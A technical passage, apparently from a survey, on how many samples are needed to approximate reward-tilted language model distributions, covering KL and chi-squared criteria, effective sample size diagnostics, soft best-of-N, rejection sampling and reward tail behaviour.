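Suppose the reward has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ under the reference model, so that a = σ/β. As before, the tilt raises the average reward by aσ, the KL divergence is a²/2, and 1 + χ² is exp(a²). Under the target, ln ρ has standard deviation a.

| a = σ/β | KL in nats | Samples by KL, exp(KL) | Range exp(KL − a) to exp(KL + a) | Samples by variance, 1 + χ² |
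|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 1 to 55 | 55 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 90 | 4 to 1,800 | 8,100 |
| 4 | 8 | 3,000 | 55 to 160,000 | 8.9 million |
| 5 | 12.5 | 270,000 | 1,800 to 40 million | 72 billion |
| 6 | 18 | 66 million | 160,000 to 26 billion | 4.3 × 10^15 |

Halving β doubles a and quadruples the KL divergence. A sampler needs about seven answers at a = 2, about 3,000 at a = 4, and exp(32), or about 8 × 10^13, at a = 8.

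The third column gives the order of magnitude at which importance sampling starts to work, but a pool of that size still represents the target poorly. At a = 4, half of the target's probability lies on answers more than four standard deviations above the reference model's mean reward, and only one reference answer in 31,600 scores that high. A pool of 3,000 answers contains no such answer about 91% of the time. The approximation exp(a²/2) omits a factor proportional to a, which changes the exponent little but is about ten at a = 4.

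### The formula for a general reward

The tilted target is an example of what physicists call a Gibbs measure, a distribution proportional to a base measure times exp(−energy/temperature). The base measure is π_ref, the energy is −r and the temperature is β. Chatterjee and Diaconis derive the required sample size for any Gibbs measure from the logarithm of its normalising constant. With θ = 1/β and

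F(θ) = ln E_ref[exp(θ·r(y))]

the derivative F′(θ) is the average reward under the target, and the second derivative F″(θ) is its variance there. For samples from the untilted model,

KL = θ·F′(θ) − F(θ)

and the standard deviation of ln ρ under the target is θ·√F″(θ). Their general formula also covers samples from a model that already has a milder tilt θ₀, in which case

KL = F(θ₀) − F(θ) − (θ₀ − θ)·F′(θ)

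For Gaussian rewards with mean zero, F is σ²θ²/2, so starting from θ₀ gives a KL divergence of σ²(θ − θ₀)²/2. A proposal at θ₀ = θ/2 therefore reduces the exponent to a quarter of its value at θ₀ = 0, from 18 nats to 4.5 when a = 6.

Differentiating the first formula for KL shows that the KL divergence rises with θ at the rate θ·F″(θ), which is θ times the variance of the reward under the current target. If the target already consists almost entirely of answers with the same top score, that variance is small, so a further increase in θ adds hardly anything to the required sample size.

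In large systems, F, F′ and F″ typically grow at the same rate, so the KL divergence grows faster than the standard deviation of ln ρ, and the threshold becomes sharp on the logarithmic scale. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove this for sequences of growing systems whose limiting F has a continuous slope at the chosen θ. A jump in the slope is a first-order phase transition, where the average reward changes abruptly. Near the jump, the target can split its probability between a low-reward group and a high-reward group, in which case no single value of ln ρ is typical.

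### KL or chi-squared as the measure of cost

The two criteria give different guarantees. Agapiou and colleagues proved that, for every φ with values between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of the self-normalised estimate is at most 4(1 + χ²)/N. This bound requires χ² to be finite but places no condition on how ln ρ varies. Reducing the root-mean-square error to 0.1 therefore takes at most 400(1 + χ²) samples, or about 22,000 at a = 2.

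Sanz-Alonso and Wang show that a sample size near 1 + χ² can also be necessary. In their theorem, the target and proposal grow more different, and 1 + χ² increases without limit. The error goes to zero if the sample size is 1 + χ² raised to any power above 1, but with any power below 1, some bounded φ has a substantial error almost every time. This appears to contradict a threshold at exp(KL), which for Gaussian rewards is only the square root of 1 + χ².

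Their theorem assumes, however, that the variance of ρ under the target is less than the square of its mean. For Gaussian rewards the variance is exp(a²) − 1 times the squared mean, so the assumption fails when a exceeds 0.83. It holds in some problems of fixed dimension as the measurement noise shrinks. Sanz-Alonso and Wang acknowledge that it may fail in high dimensions, but they also cite numerical evidence that N must grow with χ² in that setting. For strong Gaussian tilts, the theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis applies instead, and (1 + χ²)^0.6 samples are enough once a is sufficiently large.

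The coin example shows why the variance overstates the number of samples needed. The average of ρ² under the fair coin comes mostly from runs with about 84 heads, but only one run in roughly 770 billion has that many. These runs determine the variance, yet a pool of a few million almost never contains one. The target also rarely produces so many heads.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives both requirements from a limit on how unequal the weights of N samples can be. The KL divergence of the weights from equal weights is at most ln N, and their chi-squared divergence is at most N − 1. Both reach their maximum when one sample has all the weight. If the target's divergence from the proposal exceeds these limits, the weighted samples cannot reproduce it. Then, with probability at least one half, either the total weight is too high or the estimate of a particular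 average is wrong.

That average is of ln ρ in the KL version and of ρ itself in the chi-squared version. The average of ρ is much harder to estimate because rare large values dominate it. For a Gaussian target shifted by two standard deviations, with error tolerances of 0.1, Sanz-Alonso computes necessary sample sizes of about 5 for the KL version and 47 for the chi-squared version. The larger sample is necessary only for estimating averages as sensitive as that of ρ. The proofs assume that Z is known.

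Exp(KL) can also be far below the number of samples needed. Suppose the reward is pass/fail, the pass rate is one in a million, and β = 0.0724. The target then puts about half its probability on passing answers and half on failing ones. The density ratio ρ is about 500,000 for a pass and 0.5 for a failure, so ln ρ averages 6.2 under the target and exp(KL) is only 500. But only about one in 2,000 pools of 500 answers contains a pass. Here 1 + χ² is about 250,000, which is much closer to the million draws needed on average for one pass. The theorem's condition fails because no target sample has ln ρ near 6.2.

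The two criteria coincide when the target is the reference model conditioned on passing. Every passing answer then has a ratio of exactly 1/p, where p is the pass rate, so exp(KL) and 1 + χ² both equal 1/p, the average number of draws needed to find one pass. Li and colleagues treat this as direct Monte Carlo sampling of a rare event, and note that ln ρ does not vary under the target. The threshold is therefore as sharp as possible.

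They also give a case in which the variance criterion is uninformative. The target is a standard Gaussian restricted to values above some level z, and the proposal is a Gaussian with the same centre but half the variance. The proposal's tail is so thin that χ² and the mean squared error are infinite at every sample size, but the KL divergence is finite. At z = 2 the KL divergence is 6.3 nats, which puts the threshold near 550 samples. The threshold is fairly narrow because ln ρ has a standard deviation of only 0.9 under the target. The mean squared error can be infinite even when the error is small in nearly every pool, because extremely rare pools with enormous weights can account for all of it.

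The first term of the KL bound shrinks only as N^{−1/4}, whereas the typical error shrinks as N^{−1/2} when the variance is finite. The choice between the KL and variance criteria hardly matters in the main application of Li and colleagues, the standard rare-event sampler, which shifts a Gaussian proposal to the most likely point of the event. Both criteria require a sample size that grows as 1/√ε, where ε is the noise strength. For an event with a flat boundary, the KL threshold is 2/e, or about 74%, of the sample size at which the relative error equals 1. But if the boundary is strongly curved, the variance criterion can require an infinite sample size even when the KL criterion requires a finite one.

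For a tilted language model, the first step is to determine how much the reward varies under the target, in units of β. If this variation is small compared with the KL divergence, sampling begins to succeed at a sample size on the order of exp(KL). A multiple of 1 + χ² is a safe sample size whether or not the variation is small, but it is often too large to be practical.

### Diagnosing a pool from its own weights

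All these quantities depend on the unknown target, so practitioners usually estimate the accuracy from the samples. One common method estimates the variance of the estimate from the same pool and stops sampling when that variance falls below a tolerance ε. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that this test is unsound in principle. For any ε, the test passes with probability at least 1 − 4ε at or before a sample size that depends only on ε. But the required sample size grows without limit as the target moves further from the sampling distribution, so the test must sometimes pass much too early. The proof's bound on when the test passes is about 2 × 10^303 samples at ε = 0.1, so the result's importance is conceptual.

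In practice, the failure occurs much sooner. A typical fair-coin run has 50 heads and a density ratio ρ of 0.00016, so a small pool of such runs contains only tiny values of ρ, and their variance is tiny. Chatterjee and Diaconis simulated pools of up to a million runs, and the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small even though the actual error was large. They expect estimates of the KL divergence from the same samples to fail for similar reasons. They suspect that self-normalised diagnostics may also fail, but have no proof.

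The ESS has this weakness because it approaches N/(1 + χ²) only once the pool's average of w² has settled. Squaring the weights doubles the spread of their logarithms, so for Gaussian rewards this takes about exp((2a)²/2) = exp(2a²) samples, many more than the exp(a²/2) at which the estimates start to work. At a = 4, the average of w² needs about 8 × 10^13 samples to settle.

Sanz-Alonso's table for shifted Gaussians is an unintended example, because its chi-squared column comes from a simulation with 100 million draws. At a shift of 3.5, the table gives a necessary sample size of about 10,000, but the closed formula gives 173,000. Draws near 7 dominate the average of ρ² at that shift, while the largest of 100 million standard Gaussian draws is usually below 6.

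Sanz-Alonso proposed another effective sample size for cases with infinite variance, the exponential of the entropy of the weights:

ESS_KL = exp(−Σ W_i·ln W_i)

It also ranges from 1 to N, equals k when k samples share the weight equally, and is less sensitive to one heavy sample than the usual formula. But it still depends only on the weights of the answers in the pool.

### The average share of the largest weight

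Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend a diagnostic based on how much of the total weight falls on a single sample. For a pool of N samples, let Q_N be the largest weight divided by the sum of all weights, and let q_N be the expected value of Q_N. They suggest accepting N when q_N is below a threshold such as 0.01. The diagnostic does not estimate any property of the target, and Z cancels in the ratio. Because Q_N always lies between 0 and 1, averaging it over repeated pools estimates q_N reliably. In the coin example, they used 500 pools at each sample size, and q_N correctly showed that small pools were inadequate.

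This can work because the largest weight can keep a sizeable share of the total when the pool is below the exp(KL) threshold. The largest ratio in such a pool, M, is roughly the level that one reference draw in N exceeds. The other samples have ratios below M, and their expected total is N times the target's probability of an answer with a ratio below M. If ln ρ is concentrated near KL, that probability comes almost entirely from answers with ratios close to M, and the reference model produces only about one of those in N draws. The total is therefore of the same order as M. For Gibbs measures with no first-order transition between the proposal and the target, Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that q_N becomes exponentially small above the threshold but not below it.

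They became interested in the subject through Donald Knuth, who had used sequential importance sampling to count the roughly 1.6 × 10^24 paths across a 10 × 10 grid that never visit a point twice. His estimates fluctuated hugely as the sampling went on, and he asked how accurate they were. For this problem, q_N is above 0.2 at 1,000 samples, starts to get small around 10,000 and is tiny at 100,000.

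For a language model, the main drawback of q_N is that estimating it with 500 pools of 1,000 answers takes half a million generations. The Q_N of one pool requires no extra generations but varies considerably near the threshold. It also provides little information beyond the ESS, which always lies between 1/Q_N and 1/Q_N². If the largest share, Q_N, is 1%, the ESS is at least 100.

Like the ESS, Q_N therefore cannot detect rare, heavy answers that the pool has missed. In a counterexample from Chatterjee and Diaconis, the proposal chooses uniformly among a million points, while the target gives half of its probability to one point and spreads the rest evenly over the others. A pool of 1,000 draws misses that one point 99.9% of the time. The estimated variance is then zero and Q_N is 0.001, well below the suggested threshold, even though the pool omits a point with half of the target's probability.

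Some critics have tried to improve the ESS by using more than the weights. Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by the size of φ at that sample before applying the formula, so that the result depends on the quantity of interest. If φ marks a rare kind of answer, only answers of that kind count in the revised formula. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) instead addresses redundancy when an adaptive sampler uses several proposals at once. It introduces an "effective number of proposals", which accounts for how similar the proposals are.

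Rare answers need a larger pool even when the ordinary KL divergence is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that, to estimate the target's probability of an event A to within a small relative error, the threshold must use the KL divergence from the reference model to the target conditioned on A. In the earlier four-answer example at β = 1, the ordinary KL divergence is 0.05 nats, which would put the threshold at one or two samples. Answer D has a reference probability of 0.01 and a target probability of 0.021. Conditioned on D, the target is a single answer, so the divergence is ln 100 and the threshold is 100 samples. A much smaller pool will usually contain no D, and even the revised ESS cannot then show that D is missing. Detecting the omission requires information from outside the pool, such as a known correct solution whose reward is far above that of every sampled answer.

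## Choosing among N independent answers with soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N draws N answers independently from the reference model and returns one of them with probability proportional to its weight, exp(r(y)/β). Statisticians have used the same procedure since the 1980s and call it sampling importance resampling. When β is very large, the choice is nearly uniform, so the output follows the reference model. As β approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary, or "hard," best-of-N, which always returns the highest-scoring answer.

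Chatterjee and Diaconis studied averages computed from one weighted pool, whereas soft best-of-N returns a single answer. The distribution of that answer is an average over all the pools the reference model might have produced. *Stein Guidance without Gradients* (2026) points out that the bias of the returned answer differs from the error of an estimate from one pool. The bias can be much smaller, because pools that overweight an answer partly offset pools that underweight it.

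### The limit on every selection rule

Let q(y) be the probability that some rule, given N independent draws, returns the answer y. The rule can return y only if y is among the draws, and the chance of that is at most N·π_ref(y). Therefore

q(y) ≤ N·π_ref(y)

The argument holds for any way of choosing among the N answers, including soft and hard best-of-N, a person who reads them all, and a rule that knows the target exactly. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) uses this cap as the first step in proving its lower bounds.

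The ratio q(y)/π_ref(y) never exceeds N, so KL(q ‖ π_ref), the average of its logarithm under q, is at most ln N. Hard best-of-N comes within one nat of this limit when no two answers tie. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that its density ratio is N·F^{N−1}, where F is the share of reference answers that score no higher than y. Averaging the logarithm gives a KL divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N.

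The cap also limits the average reward. Among all distributions within ln N nats of the reference model, a tilted target has the highest average reward. If rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a tilted target that raises the average by aσ has a divergence of a²/2 nats from the reference model. No selection rule can therefore raise the average by more than σ√(2 ln N), which is 3.7 standard deviations for a thousand answers and 5.3 for a million.

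To compare the output with the target, use the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of answers. It equals the sum of the positive differences, so the cap implies

TV(q, π_β) = Σ_y (π_β(y) − q(y))₊ ≥ Σ_y (π_β(y) − N·π_ref(y))₊

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Block and Polyanskiy write the right-hand side as a divergence, E_N. In the four-answer example at β = 0.1, answer D alone makes E_N equal to 0.413 − 10 × 0.01 for ten draws, so every rule misses the target by at least 0.31.

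This floor also extends the exp(KL) rule to single answers. If ln ρ is concentrated near KL, almost all of the target's probability lies on answers with ratios near exp(KL), so the floor stays close to 1 until N approaches exp(KL).

### Rejection sampling with a limited number of draws

Rejection sampling needs a number M at least as large as every density ratio ρ(y). It accepts a draw y with probability ρ(y)/M and otherwise draws again. Accepted answers follow the target exactly, and it takes M draws on average to accept one.

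For a tilted language model, the largest ratio may be unknown or very large. An approximate version picks a smaller M and treats every ratio above M as M. This clipping discards a share E_M of the target's probability, so accepted answers are within E_M of the target in total variation. The sampler accepts each draw with probability (1 − E_M)/M, so it might reject all N. A larger M reduces the clipping but makes it more likely that all N draws are rejected.

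Block and Polyanskiy asked how many draws guarantee a total variation error of at most ε when we know only a divergence between the target and the reference model. If we know the χ² divergence, we need about χ²/ε draws, ignoring logarithmic factors. If we know only the KL divergence, we need exp(Θ(KL/ε)) draws, which is many more than exp(KL).

The difference comes from targets for which ln ρ is not concentrated, as in the lower-bound construction. Suppose the target gives 10% of its probability to an answer that the reference model produces once in 20 million draws, and the two distributions otherwise agree up to rescaling. Then exp(KL) is only about 4, but any rule for choosing among a million draws has an error of at least 0.05.

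*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) applied this analysis to aligning language models at inference time. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the same clipped share, E_M, in bounds that also account for errors in the reward.

### A bound for soft best-of-N

Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues analysed soft best-of-N itself in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*. By symmetry, the probability of returning y is N times the probability that the first draw is y and the rule selects it. In terms of density ratios,

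q_N(y) = π_β(y)·E[N / (ρ(y) + ρ(y_2) + … + ρ(y_N))]

where y_2, …, y_N are the other draws. Each of their ratios averages 1 under the reference model. The average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average (a case of Jensen's inequality), so

q_N(y) ≥ π_β(y) / (1 + (ρ(y) − 1)/N)

Taking logarithms and averaging over the target gives

KL(π_β ‖ q_N) ≤ E_β[ln(1 + (ρ(y) − 1)/N)] ≤ ln(1 + χ²/N)

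The last step uses Jensen's inequality again and the fact that ρ has mean 1 + χ² under the target. Verdun and colleagues write χ² as CV², the squared coefficient of variation of the weights. The bound is on KL(π_β ‖ q_N), the divergence from the target to the sampler, so it does not directly control the shortfall in the objective J, which is β·KL(q_N ‖ π_β).

The middle expression can be far smaller than the final bound. For Gaussian rewards at a = 4 with 100,000 draws, the middle expression is about 0.5 nats, while the final bound is 4.5 nats because χ² is 8.9 million. Rare, huge ratios dominate χ², whereas the middle expression depends on the ratios that target answers typically have.

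If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues can bound χ² without knowing anything else about the model:

χ² ≤ (e^{1/β} − 1)² / (4e^{1/β}) = sinh²(1/(2β))

The worst case is a pass/fail reward with a pass rate of 1/(1 + e^{1/β}), where the tilt makes passing and failing equally likely under the target. Multiplying out the square shows that the bound is below (e^{1/β} − 1)/4. The KL divergence from the target to the sampler is therefore at most ε whenever

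β ≥ 1/ln(1 + 4Nε)

For ε = 0.1, a thousand draws guarantee this accuracy down to β = 0.167, and a million draws guarantee it down to β = 0.078. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues described as common, the condition requires more than 10^434 draws.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it can be extremely pessimistic at small β. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) shows that when there are finitely many reward values, 1 + χ² tends to 1/p as β goes to zero, where p is the reference probability of the top-scoring answers. If 1% of reference answers pass a test, χ² never exceeds 99, and about 940 draws bring the bound to at most 0.1 nats at any β. The number of draws grows without limit only if the best answers are arbitrarily rare.

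### A pass rate of one in a hundred

Take a pass/fail reward with p = 0.01 and β = 0.2. The weight of a passing answer is e^5, or 148.4, and Z is 2.474. The target therefore passes 60% of the time. The density ratio is 60 for a pass and 0.40 for a failure, and

χ² = p(1 − p)(e^{1/β} − 1)²/Z² = 35.1

The bound ln(1 + χ²/N) falls to 0.1 nats at N = 335. The simpler bound χ²/N gives 351.

Because only the number of passes in the pool matters, the sampler's actual output follows from the binomial distribution.

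| Draws N | Pools with at least one pass | Soft best-of-N returns a pass | KL from target to sampler | Bound on that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.0% | 0.81 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 42.7% | 0.060 | 0.30 |
| 350 | 97.0% | 55.4% | 0.004 | 0.096 |

With ten draws, the reference model is the limiting factor, because most pools contain no passing answer. When a pool does contain one, soft best-of-N nearly always returns it. No selection rule can reach the target's 60% pass rate with fewer than 92 draws, because too few pools contain a passing answer. With a hundred draws, a rule that always picked a passing answer when one was available could match the target, but soft best-of-N falls 17 percentage points short.

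At 350 draws the output is within five percentage points of the target, and its KL divergence is about one twentieth of the bound. Individual pools are less accurate because a pool may contain one passing answer or eight, so the share of weight on passing answers has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points across pools. An estimate of the target's pass rate from a single pool is subject to that error, but answers each drawn from a fresh pool pass at a rate of 55.4%.

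For rewards between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues also show that the relative shortfall in average reward is at most M/(M + N), where M is the largest density ratio minus one. For this example at N = 350, the bound is 14% and the actual shortfall is 8%.

### How fast the error shrinks

Verdun and colleagues state a lower bound to match their upper bound. Under this lower bound, the total variation distance is at least a constant divided by √(N − 1), so the KL divergence could not shrink faster than order 1/N. This cannot be correct for large N, because Agapiou and colleagues had proved that the bias of a self-normalised average of any function φ with values between −1 and 1 is at most 12(1 + χ²)/N. The total variation distance is half of the largest such bias, so it is at most 6(1 + χ²)/N. Shin, Jun and Pang (2026) give the result in this form in *Uniform Race*.

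In the proof of the lower bound, the sampler gives every answer less probability than the target does, which is impossible because both distributions sum to one. A binary example in the same paper, meant to show that the KL bound is sharp, has a similar problem. Its approximate output probabilities sum to 1 − χ²/N because the calculation treats a term of order 1/N as negligible.

If we keep that term, the output for large N is

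q_N(y) ≈ π_β(y)·[1 + (1 + χ² − ρ(y))/N]

The corrections cancel when summed over the target. Soft best-of-N underproduces answers whose density ratio exceeds 1 + χ² and overproduces all others. For a fixed target with well-behaved weights, the total variation error shrinks as 1/N and the KL divergence as 1/N². The upper bound ln(1 + χ²/N) on the KL divergence still holds, but it overstates the divergence by a growing factor as N increases.

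### A selection rule with a smaller error

At moderate N, part of the error comes from the selection rule rather than the draws. A pool of 100 answers with exactly one passing answer matches the reference model's 1% pass rate, so soft best-of-N returns that answer with the target probability of 60%. But 37% of pools contain no passing answer. Pools with two or more return a passing answer more than 60% of the time, but not often enough to compensate.

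Shin and colleagues propose a rule that they call uniform race. It scores each answer by dividing its weight by an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and returns the answer with the highest score. Z scales every score equally, so the rule does not need its value. An answer's score divided by Z is at least M exactly when rejection sampling with threshold M would accept that answer. So if rejection sampling would accept any of the answers at a given threshold, it would accept the one with the highest score. Shin and colleagues prove that the rule achieves the rejection-sampling guarantee at the best M without requiring M as an input.

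They also prove that uniform race's total variation error is never larger than soft best-of-N's at the same N. If the density ratio is at most C, the error is at most (1 − 1/C)^N, and no rule that returns one of the N draws has a better worst case over such targets. In the pass/fail example, uniform race returns a pass 9.3% of the time with 10 draws, 48.8% with 100 and 59.8% with 350. At 350 draws its error is 0.0017, compared with 0.046 for soft best-of-N. With 10 draws the choice of rule hardly matters, because the draws usually include no passing answer.

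Shin and colleagues tested the rules on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each problem, they generated a fixed pool of responses with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored them with a reward model, and drew candidates repeatedly from that pool. On the problem they report in most detail, uniform race had a lower total variation error than soft best-of-N at both β = 0.15 and β = 0.85. At β = 0.15, the two rules still reached almost the same accuracy with larger numbers of draws. Accuracy depends only on the total probability of correct answers, so a sampler can match the target's accuracy while drawing individual responses in the wrong proportions. The target was a tilt of the fixed pool, so these tests do not measure the harm done when the pool lacks good answers.

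### Whole answers or one block at a time

A better selection rule cannot avoid the floor E_N, and for long answers that floor can require an exponential number of draws. Suppose an answer consists of m blocks, which might be tokens, sentences or reasoning steps. The reference model draws the blocks independently from the same distribution, and the reward is the sum of the blocks' rewards. The weight of the answer is then the product of m independent weights w_1, …, w_m. The average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages, so

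1 + χ² = E_ref[w²]/E_ref[w]² = Π_i E[w_i²]/E[w_i]² = (1 + χ₁²)^m

where χ₁² is the value for a single block. KL divergences add over independent blocks, so the KL divergence is m·KL₁, and exp(KL) is exponential in m as well.

Agapiou and colleagues give the same product formula for importance sampling in many dimensions. The block theorem in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* subtracts the 1 before raising to the power m, which gives (χ₁²)^m. If χ₁² is below 1, that expression would make longer answers easier to sample. Because the paper averages the reward over blocks, its exponential sample requirement applies only when β falls in proportion to 1/m.

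The earlier example with 100 coin tosses fits this model, with 1 + χ₁² = 1.16 for each toss. The bound ln(1 + χ²/N) falls to 0.1 nats at about 26.5 million runs of 100 tosses. That bound is loose, but no rule can come close to the target with only exp(KL) runs, about 3,700, because only 13.5% of pools that size contain a run with 70 or more heads, and the target produces such a run 55% of the time.

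Now select one toss at a time. For each position, draw n candidate tosses, choose one by soft best-of-n, and move on. The errors add, so the total KL divergence from the target is at most

m·ln(1 + χ₁²/n) ≤ m·χ₁²/n

This bound falls to 0.1 nats with 160 candidates per toss, but the exact binomial calculation gives a total divergence of 0.09 nats with only nine. Nine candidates for each of 100 positions make 900 tosses, as many as in nine whole runs.

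The contrast is just as large if we only want a high reward. An average of 70 heads requires a KL divergence of at least 8.2 nats from the fair coin. By the ln N cap, no method of choosing among whole runs can average 70 heads with fewer than 3,700 of them. Tossing twice at each position and keeping a head if there is one gives an average of 75. In general, if a block earns 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, Verdun and colleagues show that raising the average to μ + ε takes

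n ≥ ln(1 − μ − ε)/ln(1 − μ)

candidates per block, however many blocks the answer has. The disadvantage is that the sampler has to evaluate the reward at every block, which can be expensive if the reward comes from a large model.

### What the additive model leaves out

Verdun and colleagues acknowledge that real text does not fit this model, and the departures affect both halves of the comparison.

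Selecting among whole answers can take far fewer samples than the formula implies, just as a large particle filter need not collapse if its effective dimension stays small. When the blocks are independent but unequal, 1 + χ² is the product of the blocks' factors 1 + χ_i². If χ_i² = 1/i², the product never exceeds 3.7, however long the answer is. Something similar could happen in a text whose score depends mainly on a few early decisions.

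Dependence between blocks can also reduce the number of answers a sampler needs. Suppose the first of the 100 tosses determines all the others, so that a run is either all heads or all tails. Then 1 + χ² is at most 2 at any β, even though the run has 100 tosses and an additive reward. The number of tokens therefore does not determine how many answers are needed.

Selecting block by block, however, becomes less reliable when early blocks affect later ones. Suppose the first step of a solution uses method A or method B with equal probability. The final answer is correct 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B, and the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer. At β = 0.2, the target uses method A 89% of the time. A selector that scores only the first step gives both methods the same score, so it picks A half the time. Even if it then draws unlimited candidates for the second step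 and usually reaches a correct answer, half of its solutions will still use method B.

To reproduce the target, the selector needs the average of exp(r/β) over each step's completions, which is 134 for A and 16 for B. In the coin example, this average is the same for every candidate toss, so it cancels. In real text, it varies with the partial answer, so how much block-by-block selection saves depends on how accurately a process reward model can predict the average.

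## Bounded, unbounded and heavy-tailed rewards

Lowering β makes the tilted target harder to sample. How much harder depends on the upper tail of the reward, meaning how quickly high scores become rare among the reference model's answers. For some rewards, a modest number of answers is enough even after β falls a long way. For others, the required number grows very rapidly, and for a few, the tilted target does not exist.

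The variance of the reward under the target explains the difference, because the KL divergence rises with θ = 1/β at a rate of θ times that variance. For a Gaussian reward, the variance does not depend on the tilt. If the reward has a maximum, a strong tilt concentrates the target near it and the variance shrinks, so further tilting adds less KL divergence. If the probability of high rewards falls only exponentially, the variance grows without limit as θ approaches a finite value.

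Extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random draws, sorts distributions in a similar way. Bounded distributions such as the beta belong to the Weibull class, Gaussians to the Gumbel class, and Pareto distributions, whose tails decay as a power law, to the Fréchet class. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) applies this theory to best-of-N.

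### Counting samples near the maximum

*Fundamental Limits for Weighted Empirical Approximations of Tilted Distributions* (Iyer, Mandal and colleagues, 2025) studies how fast N must grow with the tilt for a weighted pool to match the target. For a continuous reward and a fixed tilt, it proves that the largest gap between the pool's cumulative distribution and the target's shrinks as √(M/N), up to a constant factor, where M is the 1 + χ² of earlier sections.

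When β falls and N rises together, the result depends on M/N. For bounded rewards, the theorems assume that the probability of scoring within u of the maximum, r_max, scales roughly as u^α when u is small. The tail exponent α is 1 for a uniform reward and 5 for a Beta(2, 5) reward. The probability of scoring exactly r_max must be zero.

Under these conditions, almost all of the target lies within a few multiples of β of the maximum. More precisely, (r_max − r)/β approaches a gamma distribution with shape α under the target. A pool can represent the target only if it contains many samples in that narrow band. The expected number within β of the maximum is N·P(r > r_max − β), and Iyer and colleagues prove that

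M·P(r > r_max − β) → 2^{−α}/Γ(1 + α)

where Γ is the gamma function. The number of useful samples is therefore proportional to N/M.

If M/N tends to zero, the number of samples near the maximum grows without limit, and the weighted pool approaches the same gamma distribution as the target. If M/N tends to a positive constant, that number follows a Poisson distribution with a fixed mean, so the weighted pool stays random however large N becomes and does not match the target. If M/N tends to infinity, the pool usually has no samples close enough to the maximum, and its best sample gets nearly all the weight. The simulations by Iyer and colleagues with uniform and Beta(2, 5) variables follow this pattern.

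Because P(r > r_max − β) falls roughly as β^α, the required sample size M grows roughly as θ^α, which is polynomial in the tilt θ. M can still be exponential in the length of an answer, because the tail exponents of independent rewards add. For example, if an answer's reward is the sum of m independent uniform rewards, M grows as θ^m.

### A uniform and a Gaussian reward at the same tilt

For a reward that is uniform on [0, 1], the integrals give

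M = (1/(2β))·coth(1/(2β))

where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent, which is very close to 1 when β is small. At β = 0.05, M is about 10, so a thousand draws have an effective sample size of about 100. A Gaussian reward with the same standard deviation, 0.289, has a = 5.77 and M = exp(33.3), or about 3 × 10^14.

The contrast in KL divergence is smaller but still very large. The divergence is 2.0 nats for the uniform reward and 16.7 nats for the Gaussian, so exp(KL) is about 7 for the uniform reward and 17 million for the Gaussian.

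| β | M, uniform on [0, 1] | M, rare top group | Largest M for any reward in [0, 1] | M, Gaussian with the uniform's spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 38 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.8 | 5,500 | 4,200 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 9,900 | 120 million | 3 × 10^14 |
| 0.025 | 20 | 2.1 million | 6 × 10^16 | 8 × 10^57 |

For unbounded rewards whose density falls as exp(−K·r^s) with s above 1, Iyer and colleagues prove that ln M grows as θ^{s/(s−1)}. For a Gaussian, s is 2, so ln M grows as θ². A larger s makes the tail thinner, but M still grows faster than any power of θ.

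They also state that the three regimes of M/N carry over to these rewards, but this cannot be right for a Gaussian reward. Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem shows that a pool is accurate once N is well above exp(a²/2), which is only √M. When N is well above √M but well below M, the pool therefore approaches the target even though M/N tends to infinity. The main conclusion still holds, because √M also grows faster than any power of θ.

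### Bounded rewards with rare top answers

The polynomial result is consistent with the bound for soft best-of-N, which is exponential in 1/β even though its rewards lie between 0 and 1, because that bound covers the worst reward distribution at each β. At β = 0.05, the worst case is a pass/fail reward where the reference model passes about twice in a billion attempts.

For any single pass/fail reward, M follows the exponential curve only at first, then levels off at 1/p as β falls, where p is the pass rate. If p is one in a million, M is 1.02 at β = 0.2, 465 at β = 0.1 and 996,000 at β = 0.05, close to its limit of one million.

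The rare top group in the table shows how the polynomial and exponential results fit together. One answer in a million has a reward spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, and all other rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The tail exponent is 1, as for the uniform reward, so M eventually grows in proportion to θ, but with a constant of about 50,000 instead of ½. Before that, M rises from 2.8 at β = 0.1 to 2.1 million at β = 0.025, because the target moves from the ordinary answers to the rare group. A polynomial rate is therefore a poor guide to the number of samples needed until β is small enough for the top group to dominate the target, and by then the constant may be too large for the rate to matter.

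The ceiling of 1/p also applies to any other reward whose maximum has a positive probability p, although such rewards fall outside the tail condition. For a fair die, M is at most 6 at any tilt. Iyer and colleagues use the die as an example and let the tilt grow only as a small multiple of ln N, but their condition, M/N → 0, holds however fast the tilt grows.

### Rewards with no tilted target

Suppose the reward has an exponential distribution with mean μ. The tilted target exists only if β is greater than μ, because otherwise the average of exp(r/β) is infinite. M is finite only if β is greater than 2μ. Between μ and 2μ, the target exists but M is infinite, and Iyer and colleagues note that M then cannot determine how fast the pool converges. At β = 4μ/3, for example, the KL divergence is only 1.6 nats, but ln ρ has a standard deviation of 3 nats under the target, so exp(KL) is not a reliable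 guide to the speed of convergence either.

A heavy-tailed reward has an upper tail that decays more slowly than every exponential, so Z is infinite for every β. Since the supremum of the regularised objective J is β·ln Z, J has no maximum, and policies can achieve arbitrarily high values of it.

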